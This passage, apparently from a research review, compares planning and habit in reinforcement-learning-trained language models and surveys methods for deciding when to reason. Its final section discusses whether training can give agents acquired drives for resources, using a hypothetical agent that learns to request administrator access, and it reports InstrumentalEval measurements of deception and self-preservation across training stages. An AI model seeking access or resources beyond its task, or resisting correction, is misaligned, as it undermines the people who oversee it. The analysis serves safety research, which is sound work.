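The program stores the predicted states, scores them and chooses by the scores, so this is model-based control by design, although the predictions may be wrong. An ordinary chain of thought has no such program, so researchers have to find out whether the model carries out these steps on its own.

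### Planning inside a network

An agent can plan without producing text. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level impossible. The agent learned by a model-free method, without an explicit model of the game. At each step, its network performs three rounds of internal computation before the agent acts.

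To look for a plan, the researchers trained simple probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes predicted both far better from the network's activations than from the board. Together, the predictions usually traced connected paths from boxes to targets.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the agent's plan. They designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They wrote the signal for "never" into the activations along the short route, and also wrote in the signal for the first move of the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% when they wrote in random signals. When they altered a box's planned route instead, they succeeded in 56% to 81% of cases,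 compared with 4% to 32% with random signals.

When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the plan they decoded better predicted what it did later. The agent began to solve extra levels with this added time at about the stage of training when the researchers could first decode its plans.

These results show that the network represents future actions and that these representations affect its behaviour. There is weaker evidence that it compares alternatives, mainly examples in which the agent appears to drop a blocked route and find another. The network's layout also matches the game's grid square by square, which may make this kind of planning easier to learn than it would be for a language model.

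Even so, the study weakens the assumption that a direct answer must come from a cached policy. A language model might also compute some consequences before it writes its first word. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), researchers decoded a map of a grid from a language model's activations before the model began to reason. Planning requires such a map, but finding one does not show that the model had already formed a plan.

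### Extra computation without lookahead

If a network can plan internally, written reasoning may help simply because it allows more computation. A model performs a fixed number of operations per token, so writing more tokens lets it carry out more steps that build on earlier results. For example, writing out partial sums helps with addition, even though they don't describe options or predict consequences.

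In other tasks, what the model writes does seem to matter. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) tested models on grids larger than those in their training. Models that answered directly or used the other methods tested did much worse as the grids grew, but models that first wrote out a map of the possible states still did well at twice the trained size. Mapping backwards from the goal worked better than mapping forwards from the start. The map also adds text, so extra computation could explain part of the benefit.

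The most detailed test of lookahead is *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), in which 27 language models played four-in-a-row on a four-by-nine board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, another model converted 9,696 chains of thought into trees of the moves and replies considered in each. One model ran at two levels of effort, and at the higher level its trees were larger and it won more often.

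On average, the models looked at most 1.78 moves ahead. Earlier research, using a different method, estimated that people look four to six moves ahead. Models that considered more candidate moves won more often. Looking further ahead made no significant difference to how often they won once Chen and colleagues controlled for the number of candidates.

Chen and colleagues compared two explanations of how the models chose moves. Suppose move X leads to a position that looks worth 3, but the opponent has a reply that makes it worth −4. Move Y leads to a position worth 1, and the best reply makes it worth 0. A player who uses the whole tree will choose Y, while a shortsighted player will choose X. The shortsighted explanation predicted the moves better for every language model they analysed. When only one explanation was right, it was the shortsighted one in 1,236 cases and the whole-tree one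 in 512.

They also removed parts of the reasoning from three models and had them choose again:

| Text removed | Share of moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and all analysis of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping the move's immediate consequences | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping the deeper lookahead | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |
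| Final decision and the longest analysis of a rejected move | 1.2%, 0%, 0.4% |

The reasoning therefore affected the choice, but the deeper lookahead hardly did, so the full text is misleading about what determined the move. However, a paragraph about immediate consequences might already contain a conclusion the model reached by looking further ahead.

This is a limited kind of model-based control. The models seem to consider the position after each candidate move and judge it by its appearance. An animal that plans only as far as a cue and then relies on the cue's stored value would choose the same way. Chen and colleagues suggest that this shortsightedness may be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable after a few moves. They tested only one game, and newer models may look further ahead.

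### Reasoning as a learned habit

A model might also write out reasoning because training has reinforced doing so. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied models that can answer with or without a separate block of reasoning. They used GRPO to train three such models with reasoning turned off, which the software does by putting an empty reasoning block before the answer.

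The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, improved from 17% to 43% on AIME problems. But its answers also grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflective words and phrases such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The original model scored 74% with reasoning turned on, so the training may have revived an ability the model already had.

To test this, Zhu and colleagues found a small set of directions in the original model's activations that separated the two modes. When they reset the trained model's activity along these directions to the original model's values, its accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%. The original model scored 18.9% in the same test, so the reset removed 75% of the gain from training. Resetting a control set of the same size removed 22%. Copying the trained model's activity into the original model raised its accuracy to 30.0%.

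This supports Hanna and Corrado's claim about the starting policy. GRPO's reward depended only on the final answer, but correct answers tended to resemble the model's own reasoning mode slightly more than wrong answers to the same question did. Reinforcing the correct answers therefore strengthened reasoning too. Conversely, in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025), training without reasoning changed how often models checked their work when reasoning was on.

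The results make the contrast between direct answers and planning less clear. An answer of 7,200 tokens is hardly direct, even if the reasoning block is empty. Cached tendencies also produce every word of a chain of thought, including those that propose or reject a plan. The text can still be a plan, just as a person who habitually lists pros and cons still uses the lists to decide. But the planner would have to be something the cached policy has learned to write, rather than a second system that takes over from it.

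Further training can change how a model uses its chain of thought. In *Parallel-R1* (2025), a model learned to pursue several lines of reasoning at once. Early in training, it did this near the start of its answers to explore possible solutions, but later in training it did this near the end to check a solution it already had.

### The two-step task and devaluation in language models

Researchers have given language models tests like those used to separate planning from habit in animals. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) presented the two-step task to GPT-3 as text and concluded that its choices were model-based. GPT-3 was not trained to write long chains of thought, so this result does not fit a simple division between cached answers and planned reasoning. *CogBench* (2024) included the task in a set of standard tests to measure "model-basedness".

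An older result makes such scores hard to interpret. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), researchers used an actor-critic method to train a recurrent network on a version of the two-step task, and the network's choices showed the pattern expected of a planner. With enough practice, a network can learn to switch its first-stage choice whenever a reward follows a rare transition. This rule produces the same choices as planning, but it is a stored response to recent events.

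*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a statistical model that could separate some of these influences. The statistical model treats choices as a mixture of planning to the end and planning one step ahead, and allows for an effect of the previous action. It does not assume that the language model computes the fitted values.

*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig et al., 2023) contains the closest published counterpart to devaluation. In one of its prompts, room 1 leads through room 3 to a chest with 10 dollars in room 5, and room 2 leads through room 4 to 50 dollars in room 6. The reader then starts directly in room 3 and now finds 100 dollars in room 5. A planner starting again from the lobby should switch from room 2 to room 1. In another version, the rewards stay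 the same, but rooms 3 and 4 swap destinations.

GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 on finding a goal one step away, 0.67 when a reward had changed and 0.60 when a connection had changed. It scored 0.21 on harder reward changes that required a whole new policy. Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded on simple tasks by using "cached or memorized routes" from the prompt. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are weak evidence of what they can do.

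The design also differs from devaluation because the prompt contained both the old and the new rewards, and no training had given the models a habit of choosing room 2. A wrong answer therefore shows poor planning from text, but does not show that a trained habit overcame a plan. The same is true of errors in a card-sorting test in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), in which a model, after a rule change, wrongly followed the old rule more often than it made other mistakes.

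A proper test requires first training a habit into the weights. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose such a test but have not run it. Two identical copies of an agent would earn rewards for responding to cues, one over brief training and the other over long training. The experimenter would then make the rewards worthless and test both copies without feedback. If long training creates habits, only the copy trained longer should keep responding.

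A language model might keep responding because the texts it learned from describe people acting out of habit. Schulz and Scheuber therefore propose a "told copy", which receives a description of the training in its prompt but not the training itself. If the told copy also keeps responding, the experiment does not show that training created a habit. They reviewed 43 studies that gave machines psychiatric labels or induced comparable states, and none of the studies of models trained on text used a test to rule out imitation of those texts.

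Experiments of this kind are feasible. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026), Schulz adapted a design from animal learning to train pairs of identical language models on reward. Both models in a pair received the same rewards, but only one model's rewards depended on its own answers. That model learned a new task faster in every pair. The experiment concerned control over rewards, not their worth.

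The devaluation experiment could be extended to test the planning account of chain of thought. After telling the trained model that the outcome is now worthless, the experimenter would have it answer directly on some trials and reason first on others. If direct answers come from a cached policy and reasoning adds planning, the model should keep making the old choice when it answers directly and abandon it when it reasons. The experimenter could then edit the predicted outcome in the reasoning so that the old choice looks valuable again. If the model chooses based on the consequences it has written down, it should return to that choice.

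## Deciding when to think

Reasoning takes time and tokens, and many questions do not need it. A model's choice between answering directly and reasoning first is much like a rat's choice between following a habit and planning. One rule proposed for animals, to plan only when the expected gain exceeds the value of the time spent, applies to models almost unchanged.

Let p_direct be the chance that a direct answer is right, p_reason the chance after reasoning, and c the cost of the extra tokens, in the same units as a reward of 1 for a right answer. The model should reason if

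p_reason − p_direct > c

Suppose reasoning raises accuracy to 0.85 but carries a token penalty of 0.10. If direct accuracy is 0.70, the model should reason, because the gain of 0.15 exceeds the penalty. If direct accuracy is 0.80, the gain is only 0.05, so the model should answer directly. Difficulty alone isn't enough to decide when to reason, because a problem that the model solves 5% of the time with or without reasoning is hard but gains nothing from it.

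*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) compares four formal accounts of this trade-off, all of which define the value of a computation as its expected benefit minus its expected cost, which can include lost opportunities. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) consider a model that has to solve several problems within one token limit. If 4,000 tokens would raise the chance of success by 0.3 on one problem or, split between two others, by 0.2 on each, the model should skip the first. They train a model to predict how much reasoning a problem will need and decide whether to attempt it.

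The comparison also applies partway through the reasoning. If the first half raises accuracy from 0.70 to 0.83, the second half raises it only to 0.85, and each half carries a penalty of 0.05, the model should stop halfway. *MetaCtrl* (2026) describes overthinking as a failure to make this comparison during reasoning.

### A bonus for answering directly

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, trained two small reasoning models to choose. A model answers directly by closing its reasoning block with its first token. The advantage of an attempt is

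A = r + δ − r̄ for a direct answer

A = r − r̄ for an answer with reasoning

Here r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the original model's average score on that problem, and δ is a small bonus. Direct answers become more common if p_direct + δ exceeds both p_reason and r̄. The bonus therefore plays the same role as c, and a bonus of 0.10 would reproduce the choices in the example.

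The original models almost always reasoned before answering, so ordinary sampling would have produced almost no direct answers to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced half of the sampled responses to begin with a direct answer and the other half with a word such as "Alright" that usually opens a chain of thought.

With δ at 0.05, the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote 53% fewer tokens on average across three sets of mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose by 2.4 points. It answered directly on 87% of grade-school problems (GSM8K) and 40% of AIME problems. Changing δ changed the balance:

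| Bonus δ | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length | AIME problems answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5.5 | −32.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | +2.8 | −36.1% | 19.8% |
| 0.05 | +2.4 | −53.0% | 40.4% |
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −64.5% | 83.5% |

Accuracy rose most with no bonus, so the gain probably came more from the extra training on 40,000 problems than from skipping reasoning. A method that always reasons but penalizes length gained 2.0 points and saved 25% of the tokens. Learning to choose whether to reason saved roughly twice as many tokens at similar accuracy.

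A fixed bonus for skipping reasoning penalizes a short chain of thought as much as a very long one. In the original model, reasoning added 9.2 points on GSM8K for about 700 extra tokens, and 15.4 points on AIME for about 9,900. Subtracting 2 points for every thousand extra tokens would leave a net gain of 7.8 points on GSM8K and a net loss of 4.4 on AIME, which would favor reasoning only on GSM8K. AdaptThink learned the opposite pattern, reasoning more often on AIME than on GSM8K. Whether a model should think more about hard problems therefore depends on how its developers penalize token use.

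### A single token among thousands

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, gave a model two control tokens, one for a short answer and one for reasoning, and trained it to begin every response with one of them. A right short answer earns 1, a right answer with reasoning earns 1 − c, and a wrong answer earns −1. Comparing the average rewards shows that reasoning pays if

p_direct < (1 − c/2) × p_reason

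With c at 0.2 and p_reason at 0.85, the boundary is 0.765. This rule penalizes reasoning only when it succeeds, so reasoning can be worthwhile even when success is unlikely. If reasoning solves a problem 10% of the time, the model should reason whenever its direct accuracy is below 9%. This may help explain why the trained model reasoned on every AIME problem although it solved only 27% of them.

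Plain GRPO failed at this task. It divides each token's weight by the length of the response, so the control token that opens a 500-token answer gets about ten times the weight of one that opens 5,000 tokens of reasoning. The model had almost stopped reasoning within 120 updates. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the control token a constant weight, separate from the rest of the response. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports the same collapse under GRPO and also trains the choice separately. *ADaPT* (2026) separates the reward for choosing a mode from the reward for a right answer.

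Credit assignment is difficult here because the single choice of whether to think shares its score with thousands of later tokens. *Switch-Reasoner* (2026) addresses this by forcing the model to attempt the same problem several times with thinking and several times without. The average score of each group estimates the value of the state that follows that choice, much as VinePPO's repeated completions do.

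In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and trained only the first token. Each attempt's reward is the number of successes among all attempts of the same kind at that problem, so a failed attempt can still strengthen its first token if the others succeeded. For that token, the value of the next state acts as a reinforcer, without a critic. They estimate that the method needs about 2% of AdaptThink's training compute.

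Accuracy also fell sharply, from an average of 78.6% on three mathematics tests when Qwen3-8B always reasoned to 62.0% after training, when it reasoned 45% of the time. On the two AIME tests, the trained model did no better than the original model would have done by choosing at random when to reason, at the same overall rate. On AIME 2024, random choice would score 53.0%, and the trained model scored 52.9%. On the easier MATH500 problems, the trained model beat random choice by about three points.

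Reward scaling may be partly responsible, because it compares each mode with its own average over other problems rather than with the other mode. Suppose direct answers average 0.5 across a batch with a standard deviation of 0.3, and reasoning averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a problem where direct accuracy is 0.70 and reasoning reaches 0.85, the direct token's advantage is +0.67 and the reasoning token's is −0.5. Training then favours a direct answer, although reasoning would raise accuracy by 0.15.

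### Three lengths of answer

In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) gave a model three modes and rewarded correct answers according to mode and length. A correct answer earned up to 1.3 in the quickest mode, up to 1.2 in the short mode and a fixed 1 in the long mode. The rewards in the quickest and short modes fell with every token, so the quickest mode gave the highest reward up to about 800 tokens and the short mode from there to about 3,000. In training, an answer that exceeded its mode's limit counted as wrong.

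The model learned to use the quickest mode mostly on the easiest problems and the long mode mostly on the hardest, although it was never given the difficulty ratings. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained models that always used one mode, so theirs is the fairest of these comparisons. By interpolation, a model with a fixed amount of reasoning would have needed 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy on MATH500. On AIME, where nearly every problem needs long reasoning, choosing between modes had no such advantage.

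An earlier version failed on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Correct answers took only about 300 tokens, and using more tokens did not correct the wrong ones. Since p_reason and p_direct were nearly equal, the model had nothing to learn from and settled on one mode within 50 steps.

| Method | Starting model | MATH500 accuracy, always reasoning | Accuracy after training | Tokens saved |
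|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink | R1-Distill 1.5B | 80.6% | 82.0% | 64% |
| Thinkless | R1-Distill 1.5B | 86.1% | 81.8% | 55% |
| Three modes | R1-Distill 1.5B | 79.6% | 78.2% | 41% |
| First token only | Qwen3-8B | 96.6% | 90.5% | 42% |

Skipping reasoning accounts for only part of the savings. Thinkless reasoned on every AIME problem and still cut its responses from about 18,000 tokens to 7,100, so training must have shortened the reasoning too.

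### Effort settings in commercial models

*Steering thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide covering Claude Opus 5.5, describes reasoning as optional for the model. Claude may answer a simple factual question directly and reason about a difficult bug in the same conversation. Developers set an effort level, and lower effort works like a higher per-token penalty c. No level guarantees reasoning on every request. In an earlier version, Anthropic wrote that Claude always thinks at the top two levels and warned that steering it to think less may reduce quality.

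Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort level affects how much reasoning text Claude writes, how many files it reads, how much it checks, and how far it goes before consulting the user.

According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, Gemini models by default adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request, within a level that developers can set. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* leaves more of the decision to developers. It recommends starting GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort and raising it if the better results justify the time and tokens. Developers can turn reasoning off in Terra but not in GPT-6 Astra. These guides explain the controls and don't provide evidence about what triggers reasoning inside a model.

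### Choosing without a critic

The rules for animals rely on estimates of uncertainty or reliability. In a language model without a critic, the activations might provide a substitute, since Xu and colleagues' probe could partly predict success before an answer began. But a single estimate of success is not enough to decide whether to reason, because the decision depends on the difference between p_reason and p_direct. A problem with a 30% chance of success might be one that reasoning would solve or one that is hopeless.

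A control token can learn that difference directly. If training reached the optimum of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, the log-odds of reasoning would equal its net gain divided by the temperature. In the opening example, reasoning has a net gain of 0.05 when direct accuracy is 0.70, so at a temperature of 0.05 the model would reason 73% of the time. When direct accuracy is 0.80, it would reason 27% of the time.

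In practice, Kim and colleagues found that the probability of the direct-answer token was only weakly related to accuracy, and that the relation varied between tests. A high threshold was still useful. When they let a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer directly only when this probability exceeded 0.75, it did so on 62 of 500 problems and got 93.6% of them right, with no loss of overall accuracy.

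The control token is itself part of a cached policy, so the model does not work out afresh whether reasoning will help.

A separate router can make the choice instead. *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's document of that name, describes a router that sent each request to a fast model or a reasoning model. OpenAI trained it on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct.

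A router may lack information about what the models it chooses between can do. In Fang and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter router chose reasoning for only 47% of AIME problems, and accuracy was 16.7%, compared with 27.3% for Thinkless and 14.7% for choosing at random. On GSM8K, however, the router was slightly more accurate than Thinkless and used fewer tokens.

### Turning reasoning into habit

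An animal that keeps planning the same action may come to perform it by habit. In Hanna and Corrado's theory, thinking likewise disappears once the policy can act just as well without it. Developers can also cause a similar change deliberately. In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Ping Yu and colleagues had a model reason its way to answers, then trained it to give those answers without the reasoning.

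This resembles the theory that habits form through repetition. Training on an answer makes it more likely whether or not a reward follows, and the earlier reasoning matters only because it selected the answer.

*Travel-Oriented Reasoning Large Language Model via Domain-Specific Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a related method in which one version of a 4-billion-parameter model learned from multiple-choice questions and the letters of the correct answers, while another also saw written reasoning. The paper describes the first version's reasoning as staying inside its weights. But the correct letters came with the questions, not from the model's own reasoning, and a model can learn to match questions to letters without reasoning.

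The difference matters when the task changes. Suppose a model concluded by reasoning that the ferry to an island was faster than the road, and a new timetable then makes the ferry slower. A model that stored only the answer may keep recommending the ferry, as an overtrained rat keeps responding after its reward is devalued. Direct answers gave poor results on enlarged grids, which fits this account.

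A learned choice of when to reason can also transfer badly. Before training the first token, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on its own correct mathematics answers, with and without reasoning. The model's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 58.8% to 31.1%, although it still reasoned on half of them. Guessing among the four options on the other half would have given about 42%, so the model may also have had trouble with the format. Training the first token raised accuracy to 55.4%. AdaptThink transferred better, and its smaller model gained 6.5 points on a broad test of knowledge while writing 39% less.

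### When reasoning lowers accuracy

Overthinking usually just wastes tokens. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a car going 70 miles per hour passes one going 60, and the problem is to find how far apart they will be two hours later. The original 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than 2,600 tokens before answering 20 miles. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) describes the general problem in its subtitle as a failure to ration computation across questions.

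Sometimes reasoning also makes the answer worse. Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers with reasoning and 16 without for every MATH500 problem, and the direct answers were slightly more accurate on the easiest of the five levels. The AdaptThink model trained without a bonus for answering directly still did so on 70% of GSM8K problems and half of MATH500, which also suggests that reasoning sometimes hurts. But when both modes always succeed, they earn the same reward, so some of those choices may have been arbitrary.

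Reconsidering an answer could help on hard problems and hurt on easy ones. Suppose that each time a model reconsiders, it corrects a wrong answer 10% of the time and abandons a right one 2% of the time. After ten reconsiderations, an initial accuracy of 0.40 rises to 0.71, but an initial accuracy of 0.95 falls to 0.87. With enough reconsideration, both accuracies approach 0.83.

Long reasoning can also use up a model's output limit before it answers. Google warns that when this happens, a Gemini model may return nothing, and the developer still pays for the reasoning tokens.

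## What critic-free training implies for acquired drives

Money, computing time and access to systems help an agent with almost any task, whether it is booking a flight or fixing a program. If developers reward an agent on thousands of such tasks, it might come to want these resources for their own sake, as Allport's miser wanted money. An agent with this acquired drive could keep gathering resources long after it stopped needing them for its task.

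An agent can seek resources without an acquired drive for them. It may work out that a task needs more computing time, ask for it, and stop asking once it has enough. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means.

### The argument that critic-free models are safer

GRPO trains a model without a critic, and this suggests a reassuring argument:

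1. Acquired drives develop only through conditioned reinforcement.
2. Conditioned reinforcement needs a learned value that trains the actor.
3. Critic-free training has no learned value that trains the actor.

If all three premises are true, critic-free reinforcement learning cannot give a model new drives, although the model may already have some from earlier training. A more cautious version of the argument is that conditioned reinforcement is one of several causes of drives, so training without a critic should produce fewer of them.

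The third premise holds for plain GRPO, where even a model's own value neurons do not affect the credit a token receives. But some other methods without a critic, such as Ren and colleagues' temporary values and process rewards, still credit a step for reaching a promising state. Conditioned reinforcement therefore needs an estimate of value, but the estimate need not come from a critic or last beyond one update.

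### When the reward itself contains value

Value can also enter training through the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant that assumes she chooses what she enjoys will mistake a means for an end.

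A reward model can also learn value in place of reward, because it is trained on people's choices, and people choose partly by what they expect to happen later. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps this way, a common reward-learning method recovers each state's value instead of its reward.

Their main example shows how much harm a small error can do. An agent waits in a common state until it can move on, passes through an instrumental state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a large reward, and returns to the common state. If the goal's reward is 20 and the agent needs 50 steps on average to leave the common state, it earns 19 per 52 steps, or about 0.37 per step.

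Suppose that the learned reward wrongly gives +1 for each step in the instrumental state. Each round then earns a learned reward of 21 in 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The best policy for the learned reward is therefore to stay there forever, which earns a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest possible.

An algorithm can learn this policy without a critic. The shaping theorem's guarantee does not apply either, because the agent receives extra reward for being in a valuable state, not just for the rise in value on entering it. Marklund and colleagues say that their exact definition of the error is probably too strict for real reward models, but they expect the problem to be common. The problem should not arise when a program checks only whether the final answer is right.

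### Strengthening a means with the final score alone

The premise that drives need conditioned reinforcement is the hardest to defend, because a final score can strengthen a broadly useful behaviour without it. Suppose that an agent can begin each task by asking for administrator access, and that half of its attempts succeed. GRPO then gives each successful attempt an advantage of +1 and each failed attempt −1. The agent asks for access in 60% of its successes and 30% of its failures. In 100 attempts, this gives:

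| | Successes | Failures | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks for access | 30 | 15 | (30 − 15)/45 = +0.33 |
| Agent does not ask | 20 | 35 | (20 − 35)/55 = −0.27 |

Training therefore makes the agent more likely to ask for access, even though the calculation doesn't assign a value to having it. If access helps with many kinds of task, each kind can strengthen this tendency.

It matters that the agent asks at the start. If it asked only once an attempt was going well, requests would be more common in successes without causing them. Every action available at that point would then have the same positive advantage on average, which would not change the policy. With enough attempts, outcome reward strengthens behaviour that helps rather than everything that accompanies success.

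As with the dropped minus sign, an accurate critic would give the same average credit with less noise. With λ = 0, every request would receive a credit of +0.33, the rise in expected score, so the critic would add no extra preference for access.

The two methods differ when the critic is wrong. Suppose the tasks change so that access no longer helps, and half of the attempts succeed with or without it. With GRPO, the average advantage of asking immediately falls to zero. A critic that still assigns access its old value continues to credit each request with 0.33 until training corrects that value. This is a limited point in favour of critic-free training, because an average advantage of zero does not weaken the existing tendency to ask. The GRPO agent keeps asking about as often as before unless asking reduces its reward.

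### Asking for access and wanting it

A higher probability of asking is not yet a drive. The agent might have formed a habit of asking whenever a task begins in a familiar way. It might have learned to predict when access will help. Or it might have come to treat access as worth having in any situation. These possibilities lead to different behaviour outside training:

| Situation | Habit of asking | Access as a means | Access as an end |
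|---|---|---|---|
| The task clearly does not need access | Asks | Does not ask | Asks |
| Asking has stopped working, but the agent could get access another way | Keeps asking | Uses the other way if the task needs access | Uses the other way |
| The agent must choose between access and finishing the task | Asks if the situation is familiar | Finishes the task | May choose access |

Only an agent that treats access as an end has an acquired drive in Allport's sense, because it finds new ways to get access even when access no longer serves its original purpose. During training, access usually helps and asking usually works, so all three agents could earn almost the same score, and the reward has little effect on which one develops. That depends more on what the model already represents and how it generalizes.

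A critic might make the drive more likely by strengthening any new route to access as soon as the agent gains it, even if the attempt later fails. But a lasting drive in a PPO agent would have to be in the policy, whether or not a critic helped put it there.

### Byrnes on learned desires

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives learned values a larger role. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), he describes a possible future "brain-like" AI with two learning processes. One learns how the world works and finds plans, and the other, TD learning or something similar, learns desires from reward. For example, someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief, while someone who tries a new activity and enjoys it gains a desire to do it again. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation* applies the same actor-critic account to the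 brains of humans and other mammals.

In the kind of system Byrnes describes, the learned values help choose plans as well as train behaviour, so removing them would remove the desires. This supports the premise that drives need a learned value, but only for that kind of system. PPO's critic does not choose actions, so Byrnes's account does not imply that a model trained without a critic will have fewer desires.

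Byrnes also sees risks both in continuing to update an AI's desires and in stopping. If the updates continue, the desires match the reward function ever more closely, including its mistakes. If they stop, the AI keeps desires that depend on its early experience and may not fit new situations. An acquired drive for a means that is no longer useful would be an example of this second problem, like a preference that a stale critic preserves.

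In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes explains why he does not apply this account directly to language models. He argues that they get almost all their abilities from imitating human text, and that this is why they are not ruthless by default. His explanation does not rely on the absence of a critic. He expects AI that goes far beyond human knowledge to choose actions by their consequences, and to be ruthless unless developers find a way to prevent it. A reader objected in the comments that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, and that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it becomes better at pursuing them.

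### Turner on what reward does

Alex Turner, another safety researcher, argued in 2022 that "reward is not the optimization target". *When is reward ever the optimization target* summarizes his argument as saying that an agent would come to pursue reward itself only under conditions too narrow to apply to powerful future systems. In a policy-gradient method, reward is just a weight on an update. It strengthens the processes that led to an action, whether or not those processes had anything to do with reward. An agent rewarded for writing working programs could come to care about the programs, or about having access, without caring about its score.

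The writer Gwern has objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Language models also complicate the argument because they are trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins. A model might already produce reasoning about how to get a high score, and training could strengthen that reasoning when the attempt succeeds.

Turner's argument makes a drive for reward seem less likely, but it does not count against a drive for means, such as access. If an agent requests access because it thinks access will be useful, success can reinforce that thought as well as the request. This can happen with or without a critic, since reward affects the policy through the update either way.

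### Goals from pretraining

A model could also get its goals mainly from pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. That text describes many people, real and fictional, who want money, safety or influence and explain why. Reinforcement learning would then select among motives the model can already express. The model might write in its reasoning that it will need more access later, and then ask for access because of what it wrote. This would be planning from a stated goal, which requires no learned value function.

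Such a motive might change under heavy reinforcement learning. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* assumes for the sake of argument that a model acts as a persona it learned from text. It points out that the text contains no examples of superintelligent AI, so a model that became superintelligent through reinforcement learning would have to extrapolate the persona, possibly in a direction people would not want.

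A stated goal also does not prove that a model has a drive. The models that played four-in-a-row wrote out lookahead that hardly affected their moves, and a model may similarly state a reason that did not determine its choice.

### Whether a critic would show what an agent wants

If drives can exist in the policy, dropping the critic might make them harder to find without making them less common. *Human preferences as RL critic values* proposes that a critic largely governs human behaviour, and that including one in an AI system would give developers a simpler way to read and edit the system's values.

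A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* objects that people's values depend on more than the critic. The commenter avoids heroin even though their reward circuitry would rate it highly, and argues that this avoidance is part of the actor, learned over a lifetime. The same problem appeared in an artificial agent trained on CoinRun. Its actor ran past the wall that its critic valued most, so a developer who looked only at the critic would have been wrong about where the agent was going.

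### Experiments with game-playing agents

The clearest published case of an agent pursuing a means too far is still Langosco and colleagues' agent, which collected more keys than it could use. Occasionally it spent the rest of an attempt trying to reach the pictures of its collected keys in the corner of the screen instead of opening chests. The researchers suggest that it may have learned to seek keys because collecting them is a less sparse goal than opening chests but is still correlated with reward.

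The agent was trained with PPO, which uses a critic, so the critic may have reinforced picking up keys. But successful attempts also contained more keys, so the final score alone could have strengthened key collecting, just as it strengthens asking for access.

Brown and Young also used PPO. They scored each object from some of an agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often in other pairs. The predictions were right for 89.7% of those pairs, even though the objects included colours and shapes that the agents had never seen in training. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, not just separate habits for separate mazes. Brown and Young suggest studying other algorithms in future research.

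### Instrumental goals in language models

In 2025, Yufei He and colleagues introduced InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks, to study whether language models trained by reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The tasks test for signs of six kinds of behaviour, such as deception and self-preservation. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used them to test one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of training. Another language model scored each response, and the researchers counted those that scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

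| Stage of training | Responses showing instrumental behaviour |
|---|---|
| Supervised training | 25.0% |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

A quarter of the responses already showed instrumental behaviour before reinforcement learning began, which fits the view that models learn such goals from text. Much of the later rise came from DPO, which has no critic. This is evidence that such behaviour can increase without one. The further rise by step 200 amounts to only six tasks and could be due to chance.

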